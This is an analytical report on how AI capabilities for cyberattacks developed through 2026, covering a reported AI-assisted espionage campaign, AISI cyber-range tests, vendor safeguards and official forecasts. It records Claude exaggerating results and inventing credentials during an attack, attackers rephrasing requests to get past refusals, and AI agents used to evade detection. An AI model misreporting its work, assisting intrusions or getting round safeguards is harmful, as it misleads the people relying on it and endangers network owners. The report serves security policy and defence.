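The attackers also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors also fit the January experts' view that small errors ruin a long series of steps. Requiring human approval at certain points probably helped, because someone could catch a mistake before the AI built on it.

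There are good reasons to be cautious about the account, though none of them suggests that the campaign didn't happen. The figure of 80% to 90% for the AI's share of the work is Anthropic's own estimate, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and Anthropic could see only what the hackers did with Claude. Its report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other security teams could look for on their own networks, so outsiders have to take most of it on trust. Anthropic also sells Claude, and its report ends by recommending that security teams use more AI.

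If the account is broadly right, this group handed most of the intrusion over to AI, but people still authorised the attacks. The International AI Safety Report 2025 had said in January that no published system had broken into real networks by itself, and this was therefore still true. But it had also said that state-sponsored hackers used AI mainly as an aid, which did not fit this group. The change was recent, as people were still directing the work in an operation that Anthropic identified in June 2025.

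Anthropic also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of this kind. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because the hackers were already skilled. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, which anyone can get, but they had built their own software to coordinate the AI's work, and Anthropic itself describes them as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The campaign does show how much labour AI can save a skilled group.

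### The second edition

The second edition came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, including reports of the espionage campaign. Bengio and colleagues still concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". The systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors without help. Nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish by itself. The first edition's distinction between finding vulnerabilities and completing an intrusion still applied, although people now had to do far less of the work.

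Test results were still uneven. In 2025, one AI system finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school-level hacking competition, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, which is for professionals. Good results with source code still did not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker can't see.

The evidence about real attackers changed more. The first edition reported that hackers were beginning to use AI. In the second, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were actively using it. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools that reduced the skill an attacker needed, which weakens the earlier view that AI did so only to a limited extent.

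It was much less clear whether AI had made attacks more common or more damaging. One company counted 87% more ransomware attacks on industrial organisations than the year before, but Bengio and colleagues thought AI had played a limited role in the rise in data theft and ransomware, probably secondary to other causes. Better detection can also make attacks seem more frequent. They wrote that AI had so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger.

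The conclusion about whether AI favours attackers or defenders hardly changed. The January 2025 report says the effect "remained unclear", and the February 2026 report says it "remains uncertain" who would benefit more. The reasoning changed more. The first report names two conditions under which attackers would gain, one about automation and one about access. The second omits them and says the balance depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and standards for using AI.

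This is probably more useful to a government, which can influence all three, but it is harder to test against events. With the first edition's conditions, a reader could at least ask whether AI had automated attacks faster than defences during 2025, and the competition and the espionage campaign would have been evidence for opposite answers.

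## What tests and real events have shown since spring 2026

In April 2026, an AI model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, two months after the second edition of the report had concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long attacks. By December, two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every run that finished. Meanwhile, software companies were fixing vulnerabilities at a record rate. Officials were warning of a rise in attacks, but nobody had yet observed such a rise.

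### Finishing a whole attack

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model can attempt a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimates that people would take about 20 hours to complete the attack, from surveying the network to controlling all of it.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model had solved any challenge at that level before April 2025.

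Small gains in reliability make a big difference over 32 steps. If all the steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish about 3 attempts in 100. At 96% it will finish about 27, and at 98% about 52. Real models can retry failed steps, so these aren't estimates for Mythos Preview, but they help explain how a model can go from never finishing to finishing often without a dramatic change in skill.

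ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The Decoder describes Cooling Tower as a simulation of an industrial control system. The April version had failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

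Both ranges were in some ways easy targets, because AISI had built a vulnerable path into each for the models to find, nobody was defending the network, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had been given network access.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automatic protection against malicious software. AISI planted no route through it. The models received no login details, and their only objective was to take administrative control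 of the research systems.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. The times and costs below are from AISI's technical report, as cited in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). All three models are OpenAI's.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
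| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of a technical fault. The fastest success took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve successes in twelve runs is a small sample, but it makes a true success rate below three-quarters on this range unlikely.

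AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the protected systems, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges. In January 2025, the experts thought networks were harder than source code partly because an intruder gets so little feedback. A model that can design its own experiments can produce some of that feedback itself.

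The most important limit is that nobody responded to the attack. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts. AISI therefore could not tell whether the models would have escaped detection or kept their access in a live network. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give a competent security team many chances to notice it, though a clinic without such a team might not notice anything until the following week.

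AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models skip part of the attack, because they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz lists other differences from real networks: some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the range had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. The lack of forgotten systems probably made the range harder to break into than many real companies, as Equifax's forgotten application suggests. AISI calls its findings a floor because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on them.

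The security company Irregular was less impressed by the same model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities and posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on individual evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy is hardened compared with The Last Ones, but "hardened" covers a wide range of networks. Zero Energy also hardly tested evasion, the skill that had barely improved in Irregular's tests.

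OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical" if, without human help, it can either write working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November, two years after rating o1's cyber risk as low. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported the rating for both Astra models. The evidence is better for the second part of the definition than the first, since results from one simulated network can't show that a model can break into many real ones.

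### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, rather than putting it on general sale, so that they could secure their own software. It provided up to $100 million in credits to pay for this access. The January 2025 report had warned that attackers could gain if some defenders lacked the best AI. Glasswing tried to give a head start only to the defenders Anthropic chose.

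The size of this head start depends on how much better Mythos Preview was than the models attackers already had. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about exploiting vulnerabilities and finding them. It combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring how well a model writes exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

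The evidence on finding vulnerabilities looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* puts the number of Firefox vulnerabilities the model reportedly helped to find at 271, but nobody disclosed how serious they were. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks.

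But Glasswing also brought a lot of money, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget. Epoch AI's best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people and AI tools had already checked unusually thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and an unusually clean one, so this result can't show how the model compares with earlier tools on neglected code. Epoch AI thought the model's practical advantage in this work was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which vulnerabilities mattered, which saves people time.

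If Epoch AI is right, restricting Mythos Preview mostly kept attackers from using a model that was better at writing exploits, and only for a while. In September, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to all paying ChatGPT users. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for 41 vulnerabilities in a browser component. In June, the strongest models had still differed in their scores on that test. The defenders in Glasswing therefore had a head start of about five months.

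Criminals who want to use GPT-6 Astra for hacking still have to get past its safeguards. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% failure rate still matters because an attacker can rephrase a request many times, although each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to customers it considers risky.

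These protections don't apply to open-weight models, which will probably get better at hacking as they get better at programming and reasoning. The NCSC expects that during 2027 they will match the abilities seen on Zero Energy, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It bases this on AISI's finding that they are four to six months behind the best closed models. Their progress will also help some defenders, because no government can cut off access to a model already on a hospital's own computers. By contrast, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend foreign access to a version of Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable it, as Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reports.

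### More patches, more AI in attacks, and no surge

The clearest change outside the tests is the number of patches. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. This is progress for defenders, but it also gives administrators far more to install. An organisation that was already behind with its updates in 2025 will fall behind faster unless it changes how it works.

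Attackers were also using AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives two examples from industry reports. In February, someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to attack devices on a large scale, and reportedly got into several with stolen login details. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. In June, investigators described a more sophisticated operation, in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products and make it harder to detect.

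The February case is better evidence that AI can help unskilled attackers than the 2025 espionage campaign, whose operators were already experts. But it is weak evidence that AI can defeat good security, since a second login check would probably have stopped much of the attack. The June case may matter more in the long run, because attackers were already using AI to work on getting past detection, the defence missing from Zero Energy.

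Booz Allen Hamilton (2026) cites a Google report that attackers used a zero-day exploit, written with AI's help, against a widely used administration tool. Google inferred AI's involvement from signs such as a made-up severity score in the code, so it is reasonably suspected but not proven. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means.

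None of this amounted to a surge. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (22 September 2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. Martin then reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (3 November 2026) that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of vulnerabilities found.

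The absence of a surge is encouraging but hard to interpret. Victims often discover intrusions late, and GPT-6 Astra had been widely available for only a few weeks. Safeguards and faster patching may also have prevented one. The available counts don't settle the question. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, but gives no figure for the same months of 2025 or for how many incidents involved AI.

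### Why officials expect attackers to gain first

On 22 June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said in a statement. Reuters found the statement light on details. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the alliance said that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, but it set no threshold for judging whether the predicted transformation had happened.

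Horne's warning on 3 November was more specific. He saw a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. This is the January 2025 report's argument about a transition period, now with a timeframe. The NCSC also thought it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. That forecast is easier to check, but a single attack would fulfil it, even if defenders had stopped hundreds of others.

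After Zero Energy, the NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies reports that the agency thought the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. The agency did not think the test proved that AI could reliably defeat any hardened organisation, and it expected such attacks to be detectable. It told organisations to patch systems connected to the internet within hours. Most British businesses had no policy of patching them even within two weeks, according to the figures Murphy and Stone cite.

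Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave the most careful argument for an attackers' advantage in a blog post on 21 September. He starts by arguing that AI is good at tasks with a clear signal of success. An attacker's tool gets that signal because an exploit either works or it doesn't, while an AI system doing defensive work often has no clear way to tell when it has succeeded.

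Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. A faulty patch or a badly chosen firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, as the CrowdStrike update did in 2024, whereas a failed attack does the attacker little harm. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, so defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

Zhang and colleagues' tests on the AI Cyber Challenge vulnerabilities support his point about defenders' unclear signal, since human reviewers rejected more than a third of the AI-written patches that had passed every automatic check. But his argument is weaker for work away from live systems. A developer who searches unreleased code for vulnerabilities gets the same clear signal as an attacker, a crash that anyone can reproduce, and a mistake there can't take down a hospital.

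### The case for defenders

The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with defenders. In its November review, it notes that defenders own or operate the environment, can add sensors to it, can change it, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour there. An intruder, human or AI, has to learn the network while trying not to look unusual. Zero Energy's models did not have to avoid looking unusual. The NCSC adds that the defenders' advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment, which is compatible with Chismon's view of what defenders can do today.

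Defenders can also use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses before anyone attacks them. The British government planned a four-week trial of this, Project DROMOS, then extended it to live government networks, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. The NCSC plans to do similar work across the wider economy through a new £70 million centre. This could help organisations that would never buy or run such a tool themselves, if someone fixes the problems it finds.

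In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, Aybars Tuncdogan finds a hopeful precedent in the 2000s, when the spread of easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit raised similar fears. Attackers used the tools, but defenders also adopted them to test their own security, and they became standard for both. Tuncdogan expects the same with AI. He argues that the danger is greatest before defenders adapt, and that they can reduce most of the short-term risk by adopting AI quickly.

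The comparison with Metasploit is persuasive about security teams, which did learn to use it. It is less reassuring about organisations that never had a security team, and today's tools do far more of an attacker's work than Metasploit did. Adoption is also slow for reasons that better models won't remove. The experts GAO consulted named cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing systems. Tuncdogan adds dependence on a few foreign suppliers, and wants Britain to use the best commercial models for most work and build its own for the most sensitive code.

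Chismon suggests using AI first for tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts. For anything riskier, the NCSC asks organisations to consider how far an action reaches, how critical the system is, how predictable the result will be and whether they can reverse it. The government is also spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents that will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Detection fits Chismon's advice well, but blocking means acting on live systems, and he thinks nobody has yet solved how to do that safely without human approval.
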